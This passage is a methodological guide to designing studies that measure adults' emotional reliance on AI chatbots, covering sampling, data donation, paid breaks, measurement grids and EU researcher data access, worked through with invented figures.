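Companies remove companions without any of these precautions. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) found that no platform had deliberately designed how such a relationship should end. A forum summary of what appears to be the same work, *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, lists proposals including advance notice, a gradual "sunset mode" and readable copies of old chats. Letting people go back to an earlier version may also help, though the evidence for this is a prediction about an imagined loss. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues asked 320 users of AI companions to imagine an update, and those who imagined their companion turning cold expected to mourn less if they could restore the old version (39 out of 100, compared with 51).

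Researchers can avoid causing harm themselves by studying losses that will happen anyway. OpenAI gave two weeks' notice before removing GPT-4o in early 2026, which was long enough to recruit users, ask how they were sleeping and whom else they talked to, and ask again after the model was gone. Researchers could also have offered help to those who took the loss badly.

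## Designing a study that combines the measures

A paid break from a chatbot shows how people cope without it, but not how many people turn to one for comfort. Surveys and logs have different gaps, and researchers can fill some of these by using several methods on the same people, as long as no measurement distorts the next. Suppose a university team plans such a study of adults who use a chatbot at least weekly. All the numbers for this study are invented.

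### Fixing the claim

The team starts by writing down the claim it wants to test: "At least 1% of adults in this country who use a chatbot weekly rely on one emotionally." A claim like "People rely emotionally on AI" would be too vague to disprove.

The study then needs a rule for who counts as reliant. Here, a person counts if they turn to a chatbot for comfort, support or company in each of two consecutive weeks, and said beforehand that they would miss it a lot or had nothing to replace it with. Daniel, who has two short sessions a week, meets this rule, but Marta doesn't because she would switch to a competitor's product.

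Next, the team decides what would count against the claim. If the whole 95% interval for the share of reliant users lies below 1%, the claim is wrong. If the interval includes 1%, the result is inconclusive. The team also sets a test for its own questionnaire. If people who expect to miss the chatbot a lot feel no worse during a real break than people who don't, the question about missing it does not predict how people feel during a break, and the team must report that.

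The team should preregister all this, which means publishing it before collecting any data. For *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) registered their design and a set of exploratory questions on the Open Science Framework, a public website for research plans. No result can refute an exploratory question, so a team that is testing a claim must also register the result that would refute it. The team should register its thresholds too, because requiring comfort-seeking in one week instead of two could change the estimate a great deal, and researchers who have seen the data may favour the threshold that gives the more interesting result.

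### Drawing the sample

To estimate prevalence, the team needs a probability sample, in which every weekly user has a known chance of selection. A company could draw one from its list of accounts, though it would reach only its own customers. The university team could use a survey panel recruited by post from randomly chosen addresses. An open invitation would be cheaper, but it would attract people with strong feelings about chatbots.

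If 2% of weekly users are reliant, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 20 of them. The 95% interval for prevalence would run from about 1.3% to 3.1%. That may be precise enough for an overall estimate, but 20 people are too few to study what reliant users have in common.

The team therefore draws 500 people from the heaviest-using tenth of weekly users and 500 from the other nine tenths. It finds that 60 of the heavy users (12%) and 5 of the others (1%) are reliant. That makes 65 cases instead of 20, but dividing 65 by 1,000 would give 6.5%, about three times too high, because heavy users make up half of the sample and only a tenth of the population. The team has to weight each group by its real size:

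prevalence = 0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.1%

Oversampling heavy users doesn't make this estimate more precise. Its interval is about 1.5% to 3.3%, as wide as before, because most of the uncertainty comes from the five cases among lighter users. With eight such cases instead of five, the estimate would have been 2.6%. A team that wanted only the prevalence would get a slightly more precise estimate with about 270 heavy users and 730 others. The equal split suits a team that also wants to study reliant people closely.

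The study still needs the lighter users, who account for 0.9 of the 2.1 percentage points. More than two in five reliant people are therefore outside the heaviest tenth, including Daniel, and a study of heavy users alone would miss them.

An outside team has to sort people by how much they say they use chatbots, and many will misreport their use. These errors make the oversampling less efficient but don't bias the estimate, provided the team weights people by the group it drew them from. If it moved someone to the other group after seeing their log, the weights would no longer match people's chances of selection.

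### Asking first, then recording

The hypothetical questions come first because every later step could change the answers. Someone who has spent two weeks reporting each session, or has seen a chart of their own use, is no longer guessing the way ordinary survey respondents do. Cheng and colleagues asked people how they used AI before showing them their logs, and mentioned possible benefits but not harms, to avoid suggesting that some uses were shameful.

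The team asks everyone two main questions: whether they would give up all AI chatbots for the week starting next Monday for $40, and how much they would miss them. Both questions come with a neutral reminder that real choices can differ from imagined ones. The team also asks what people would do instead and whether they have been through an outage.

The study then asks participants for their usage logs. *A framework for digital trace data collection through data donation* (2020) proposes that participants request their records from each company and save them on their own devices. A program on the device extracts the variables the researchers need, and participants then decide whether to send them. Participants can therefore look at the particular file before consenting to share it, and the researchers never have to hold the conversations.

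Cheng and colleagues came close to this. Their participants downloaded a file of labels and totals, which they could inspect before deciding whether to share it. However, the labelling took place on Google's servers, as the team told participants twice. A team studying emotional reliance could run an open model on its own machines, so that no additional company sees the messages. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella removed names and contact details in the donor's browser, and published the labels for each conversation but not the text.

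Consent can also be partial. *Trust by Context, Not by Design* (2026) describes an experiment in which donors used a consent screen to choose what data to share, for what purpose, where researchers would store it and for how long. Daniel might use such a screen to share the times of his sessions but not what he wrote about his mother.

Each chatbot export covers only one service. Most phones record the time spent in each app, so the team can ask participants for that record to find out which other services they use. *What is the best way of collecting data donations* (Asensio, Bosch and Roberts, 2025) compared ways of collecting these records during online surveys. The records could show that someone whose ChatGPT history looks unemotional spends an hour a night on Replika. They contain no messages, so the team would have to ask that person how they use Replika.

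Recent guidance treats data donation as a substantial project. *Best practices for studies using digital data donation* (2025) describes the errors that can arise at each step. D3I's *Workflow*, which summarizes an earlier version of that paper, advises researchers to prepare the study design, the extraction program and the donation website together, then get ethical approval and run a pilot. It lists five kinds of expertise, including law and software engineering. *Digital Data Donation With Adolescents*, by Yap, Skeggs and colleagues, reports a large two-week study that tested the feasibility of donation with teenagers.

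Many people will refuse to donate their data however good the software is. According to *Can't Get Enough Data* (Rodewald, Keusch and colleagues, 2025), donation rates typically don't exceed 25% when researchers ask at the end of a survey. Researchers could instead present the project as a data donation study from the start. A larger share of participants might then donate, but some people who would have answered the survey might never join. The team should therefore count refusals from the first invitation onwards, or this approach will look better than it is.

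The team then runs two weeks of experience sampling. It prompts people at random times and after they use a chatbot, and asks every evening whether they turned to one for comfort that day. Daniel makes about four visits in that time, enough to distinguish a routine from a single bad week. The team also learns how each person usually feels, which it needs to know before it takes anything away.

### Using real offers to correct imagined ones

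In the third week, the team makes the $40 offer real for 400 people, chosen at random from each group. It uses the same wording as before, blocks all chatbots for those who accept, and applies the safeguards that any removal of emotional support requires. Keusch (2024) lists a similar study of Instagram, in which researchers surveyed treatment and control groups before and after seven days. A week also suits this study because it includes both of Daniel's visits.

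Each of the 400 has now answered the same question twice, once in imagination and once for real.

| Group | Imagined answer | People with a real offer | Really accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heaviest tenth | Yes | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Heaviest tenth | No | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Other users | Yes | 150 | 120 | 80% |
| Other users | No | 50 | 10 | 20% |

These shares let the team estimate what the 600 people without a real offer would have done. Chance alone decided who received one, so the two sets of people should differ only by luck. Among the 300 heavy users without an offer, 160 had said yes and 140 no:

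expected acceptances = 160 × 0.50 + 140 × 0.10 = 94, or 31%

Among the 300 other users without an offer, 220 had said yes and 80 no:

expected acceptances = 220 × 0.80 + 80 × 0.20 = 192, or 64%

After weighting the combined sample to the population, the team estimates that 72% of weekly users say they would take the money, but only about 61% would take it. The correction is much larger for heavy users, from 52% to 31%. If the team had applied the lighter users' shares to the 300 heavy users, it would have predicted that 52% of them would accept, missing the gap between answers and behaviour in the group where it was largest. The team therefore has to calibrate separately for any group that might answer differently.

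Calibration adds little to the overall figure, since the 400 real decisions alone give an estimate of 61.5%. It is more useful for smaller groups among the other 600 people, such as those who live alone, and for a later survey that relies mainly on the imagined question. That survey should still include a few real offers, in case the gap has changed. The corrected figures are no more certain than the shares used to calculate them. For example, the 50% for heavy users comes from 100 people, so its margin of error is about ten percentage points either way.

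People may also stick to their first answer to seem consistent, which would make imagined choices look more accurate than they are. To check for this, the team could make real offers to some extra people who never saw the imagined one. Testing only $40 would also show only how people respond to that sum. To correct imagined choices across a range of prices, the team would have to vary the sum at random in both questions.

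### What the break can show about loss

The random offers also provide a comparison group for the break. Suppose low mood, on a scale from 0 to 100, rises by 1.9 points more in the third week among the 400 people with an offer than among the 600 without. Only 190 of the 400 (47.5%) accepted and went without chatbots. If the offer made no difference to those who refused, the whole rise came from those who accepted:

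average effect of the break = 1.9 / 0.475 = 4 points

Comparing the 190 directly with the 600 would be a mistake, because people who accept $40 probably depend less on chatbots to begin with. The earlier experience sampling also makes the estimate more precise, because it lets the team measure how each person's mood changed. If those changes have a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% interval for the effect is about 1.3 to 6.7. If the team had only third-week scores, which might vary twice as much between people, the interval would be twice as wide and would include zero.

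The team can't calibrate predictions of loss as easily as choices. Everyone who receives an offer either accepts or refuses it, but only those who accept show how they feel during the break. Of the 65 people found reliant, about 26 would receive an offer. If eight accept and six of them clearly miss the chatbot, then at least six of the 26 (23%) would miss it during a break. If all 18 who refused would have missed it too, the figure would be 24 (92%).

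The data from the break can't narrow that range. The team could offer a shorter break, such as one weekend, to those who refused, or watch how they respond to the next outage. It should also ask why they refused.

### Going back months later

The last step is to repeat the questions after about six months, because dependence may develop too slowly for a short study to detect. In the five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues, people grew more attached to the AI but did not report more dependence. Suh and colleagues questioned 114 of the 149 participants again a year later. Those who had reported stronger motives for using AI, whether for escape, company, entertainment or practical help, now scored higher on a scale of problematic use. Using AI for emotional purposes accounted for more of this link than how often people used it.

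That result supports asking people why they use a chatbot, but it is weaker evidence that emotional use leads to problems. Suh and colleagues measured problematic use only at the end, so some people may have had the problem from the start. Their scale also kept the statement about turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety. That is itself an emotional purpose, so part of the link comes from asking nearly the same thing twice.

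They also left out the statements about feeling anxious without access and trying but failing to cut down, because another questionnaire in the survey had similar items. These are the two clearest signs of dependence in the original scale. The university team should ask about both at the start and after six months. It should also ask anyone who has stopped using chatbots why they stopped.

### How quickly the cases run out

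Even a sample of 1,000 can leave the team with few reliant people at each stage. The table assumes that a quarter of both reliant and non-reliant participants donate logs, and that the follow-up rate is close to that of Suh and colleagues.

| Stage | Participants | Reliant participants |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the questions and experience sampling | 1,000 | 65 |
| Donate logs | 250 | 16 |
| Receive a real offer | 400 | 26 |
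| Accept the break | 190 | 8 |
| Accept the break and have donated logs | 48 | 2 |
| Answer again after six months | 770 | 50 |

Only two reliant people would have provided every kind of evidence. To get 50, the team would have to start with about 25,000 participants. A more efficient approach would be to wait until the first two weeks are over, then ask everyone found reliant for logs, offering them more help and a higher payment, but ask only one in five of the others. The results can still represent all users if the team records each person's chance of being asked and uses it to weight the results. The team should not push reliant people harder to accept the break, because they have the most to lose.

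A company already has logs for every account, so it could ask a random sample of users for permission to link their survey answers to their logs. In Europe, outside researchers may soon be able to request some of that data. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. According to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties.

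One of those duties is to give data to vetted researchers. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), researchers must belong to a research institution, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. They must also study a systemic risk, and the law's list of such risks includes serious harm to mental well-being. They apply through an online portal, and a national regulator normally has 80 working days to decide. If it approves the application, it may require them to analyse sensitive data inside a secure system, without taking copies away.

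Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator, oversees OpenAI's European service. According to its *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, researchers can also start with the regulator in their own country, which makes a first assessment and forwards the application.

It is unclear how much this will help anyone who studies emotional reliance. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, while most people mainly use ChatGPT to chat. They think the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but the question is unsettled. Researchers might have the best chance with a modest first request for the number of European accounts at each level of use. They could then check how far their donors differ from other users without seeing any messages.

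### A grid of traits and methods

Converting every measure to a common scale and averaging them into one reliance score would hide disagreements between the measures. If one person scores 90 on stated reliance and 10 on logged emotional use, another scores 10 and 90, and a third scores 50 on both, all three average 50. But the first may use an app that the log doesn't cover, the second may not realise how often they seek comfort, and the third may be a moderate user whose answers are accurate.

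A better way is to arrange the measures in a grid, with traits (what the team wants to know) in the rows and methods (how the team finds out) in the columns.

| Trait | Questionnaire | Usage log | Experience sampling | Paid break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent use | Recalled hours | Minutes and days across apps | Share of random prompts that follow use | Time that becomes free |
| Emotional use | Recalled reasons for use | Share of conversations that seek comfort | Reason for opening the chatbot | Where the person seeks comfort instead |
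| Felt loss | How much the person expects to miss it | Messages about an outage after it ends | Feelings on days without access | Change in mood, compared with people who received no offer |
| Use against one's wishes | Failed attempts to cut down | Use beyond a limit the person set | Opening it after deciding not to | Attempts to get round a block the person wanted |

Two measures in the same row should agree because they concern the same trait, but measures in the same column may also agree just because they use the same method. Someone who likes to tick "strongly agree" will score high on every questionnaire, and someone who does all their chatting on an untracked tablet will score low on every log measure. The team can tell the two kinds of agreement apart by comparing correlations, as in this invented example.

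| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Emotional use in the questionnaire and emotional use in the log | 0.30 |
| Emotional use and frequent use, both in the questionnaire | 0.60 |
| Emotional use in the log and frequent use in the questionnaire | 0.15 |

If the questionnaire and the log both measured emotional use well, the first correlation should be the highest, but the second, at 0.60, is twice as high. People who use chatbots more may also use them more emotionally, but the log data only weakly support that. Much of the 0.60 therefore probably reflects how people answer questionnaires. A team without logs would have had only the 0.60 correlation.

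Cernat, Keusch and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Measurement Quality in Digital Trace Data and Surveys*, applied this approach to 1,815 German smartphone users. They measured five activities, such as making calls and using social media, in five ways. Three were survey questions with different answer formats, and two were the number and total duration of activities in the logs. Their model divides each measurement into three parts:

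measurement = trait + method + random error

The trait part of the variation is what different methods of measuring the same trait have in common, while the method part is what measurements of different traits share only because they come from the same method. On average, the trait accounted for only 35% of the variation. Surveys and logs barely correlated for many activities, though they agreed somewhat better for social media.

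When Cernat and colleagues analysed the surveys or the logs alone, the measurements looked much better than when they analysed the two together. Consistent results within one method are therefore weak evidence that it measures what researchers think it does. The logs were better than the surveys overall but poor for text messages and photos, so the researchers advise against treating logs as the standard for judging surveys. They also suggest that surveys may record how people perceive their use while logs record the use itself, in which case a low correlation between the two would not mean that either was wrong.

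A statistical model like this needs hundreds of people with complete data, so the university team could apply it to the questionnaires and experience sampling, and perhaps to the logs, but not to the break. Oberski, Kirchner and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating the quality of survey and administrative data*, developed a more general version that allows for random and systematic errors in both surveys and official records. The version that Cernat and colleagues used can't detect an error in the average. If everyone reported half their true use, the correlations would be perfect but the total would be half the true figure.

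### Reading the disagreements

For individuals and small groups, the way survey answers and usage logs disagree is often more informative than any coefficient. This table lists the main patterns of disagreement and what the team should check before settling on an explanation.

| Stated reliance | Logged emotional use | During a break | Likely explanations | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Unknown | Use on another app or device; rare sessions that matter a lot; comfort from conversations that look practical; exaggeration | Phone records of other apps; reasons given in experience sampling |
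| Low | High | Unknown | Embarrassment; not noticing one's own habits; fiction or role-play that the classifier took literally | The person's own account of a few labelled conversations |
| High | High | No distress | Reliance without dependence, if the person missed the chatbot but coped; emotional use that is easy to replace; secret use; an unusually easy week | What the person did instead; other devices; mood in the following weeks |
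| High | High | Distress | Dependence, unless something else went wrong that week | Timing of the distress; whether it eased when access returned |
| Low | Low | Distress | Lost work or convenience; reliance that neither measure detected | What the person was trying to do when they missed it |

Daniel could easily fall into the first row. He says that he would miss his chatbot, but his log contains two short sessions a week, some about laundry. His answers on the evenings after his visits would show that he isn't exaggerating, but a team that trusted the log would conclude that he is.

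For cases in the second row, the team should not readily assume that the log is more accurate than the participant's own account. Nearly all the participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues accepted the analysis of their logs, but someone who writes love scenes with a fictional pirate for fun can reasonably reject the label "companionship".

The fuller set of measures matters most when a person reports high reliance and logs high emotional use but shows no distress during the break. If they spent the week calling an old friend and felt fine, they had an alternative all along, but a team with only a survey and a log would probably report dependence because the two agree. The team should report how many people show each pattern, including patterns it can't explain, instead of classifying everyone as "reliant" or "not reliant".

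### Cheaper versions

Few teams have the resources to do all of this, but a team that uses only one method can still do useful work if it claims only what that method can support.

A team with only a survey should still use a probability sample. It can ask about specific recent events, such as the last outage, and use separate questions for frequency, comfort and expected loss. If it has a little money left, making even 100 real offers would show whether people's answers about hypothetical offers are roughly right or badly wrong.

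A team with only logs can count people who seek comfort week after week, have human readers check a random sample of the labels, and report results under several thresholds. It can also measure how soon people return after an outage. If people who often seek comfort return sooner than equally frequent users who don't, that is some evidence that they missed the service. The team should compare outages at the same time of day, since everyone returns late after an overnight one.

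A third option is to compare a survey and logs without linking individuals. Voncken wrote survey questions in advance to match what a ChatGPT export can show, such as sessions per week and typical message length. The survey had 93 respondents, and the main comparison was between 24 of them and 24 sets of logs. Session lengths were similar in the two sources, but the share of paragraph-length messages was about 54 percentage points higher in the survey than in the logs. With such small groups, only large differences would show up clearly.

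| Evidence | Strongest claim it permits |
|---|---|
| Survey of a probability sample | "About 3% of weekly users say that they seek comfort from a chatbot every week and would miss it a lot." |
| Logs from one service | "About 3% of active accounts on this service had conversations labelled as seeking comfort in at least six of the past eight weeks." |
| Survey and logs, not linked | "As a group, users report about as much use as the logs show, but describe its purpose differently." |
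| Survey with some real offers | "About 61% of weekly users would give up chatbots for a week for $40." |
| All measures on the same people | "About 2% of weekly users rely on a chatbot emotionally, and those who took a break missed it." |

Even the last claim covers only people who accepted the break. None of the first four claims mentions dependence, because none of those studies could show that use went against people's wishes or that losing access caused distress. A survey could at least report how many people *say* they have tried and failed to stop.

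### Checking a published figure

The same considerations apply to other people's published figures. The table uses one from the Elon University survey, in which 24% of companion users said they would miss it a lot if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters.

| What to check | Why it matters | The 24% figure |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator | A share of users, accounts, messages or adults can differ many times over | Companion users; as a share of online adults, it is 6% to 7% |
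| Time window | More people do something at least once in a year than in a week | Any companion use in the past six months |
| Threshold | A looser definition counts more people | "A lot"; including "a bit" raises it to 64% |
| Missing people | Those who refuse, drop out or use another product may differ from the rest | People who are not online, and AI users who did not qualify as companion users |
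| Control of the data | Whoever chooses the sample, the labels and the results to publish can affect the figure | A university with a polling company, not a chatbot maker |
| Test against behaviour | People may not act or feel as they predict | None; nobody observed these people without AI |

A figure can be weak on one of these points and still be useful. The 24% is a reasonable estimate of what American companion users expect to feel, and repeating the survey with the same wording could show whether that share rises next year. A newspaper would mislead readers if it wrote that a quarter of Americans can't cope without AI, because that would apply the figure to all Americans instead of companion users, describe a stronger reaction than the survey asked about, and treat a prediction as an observed fact.
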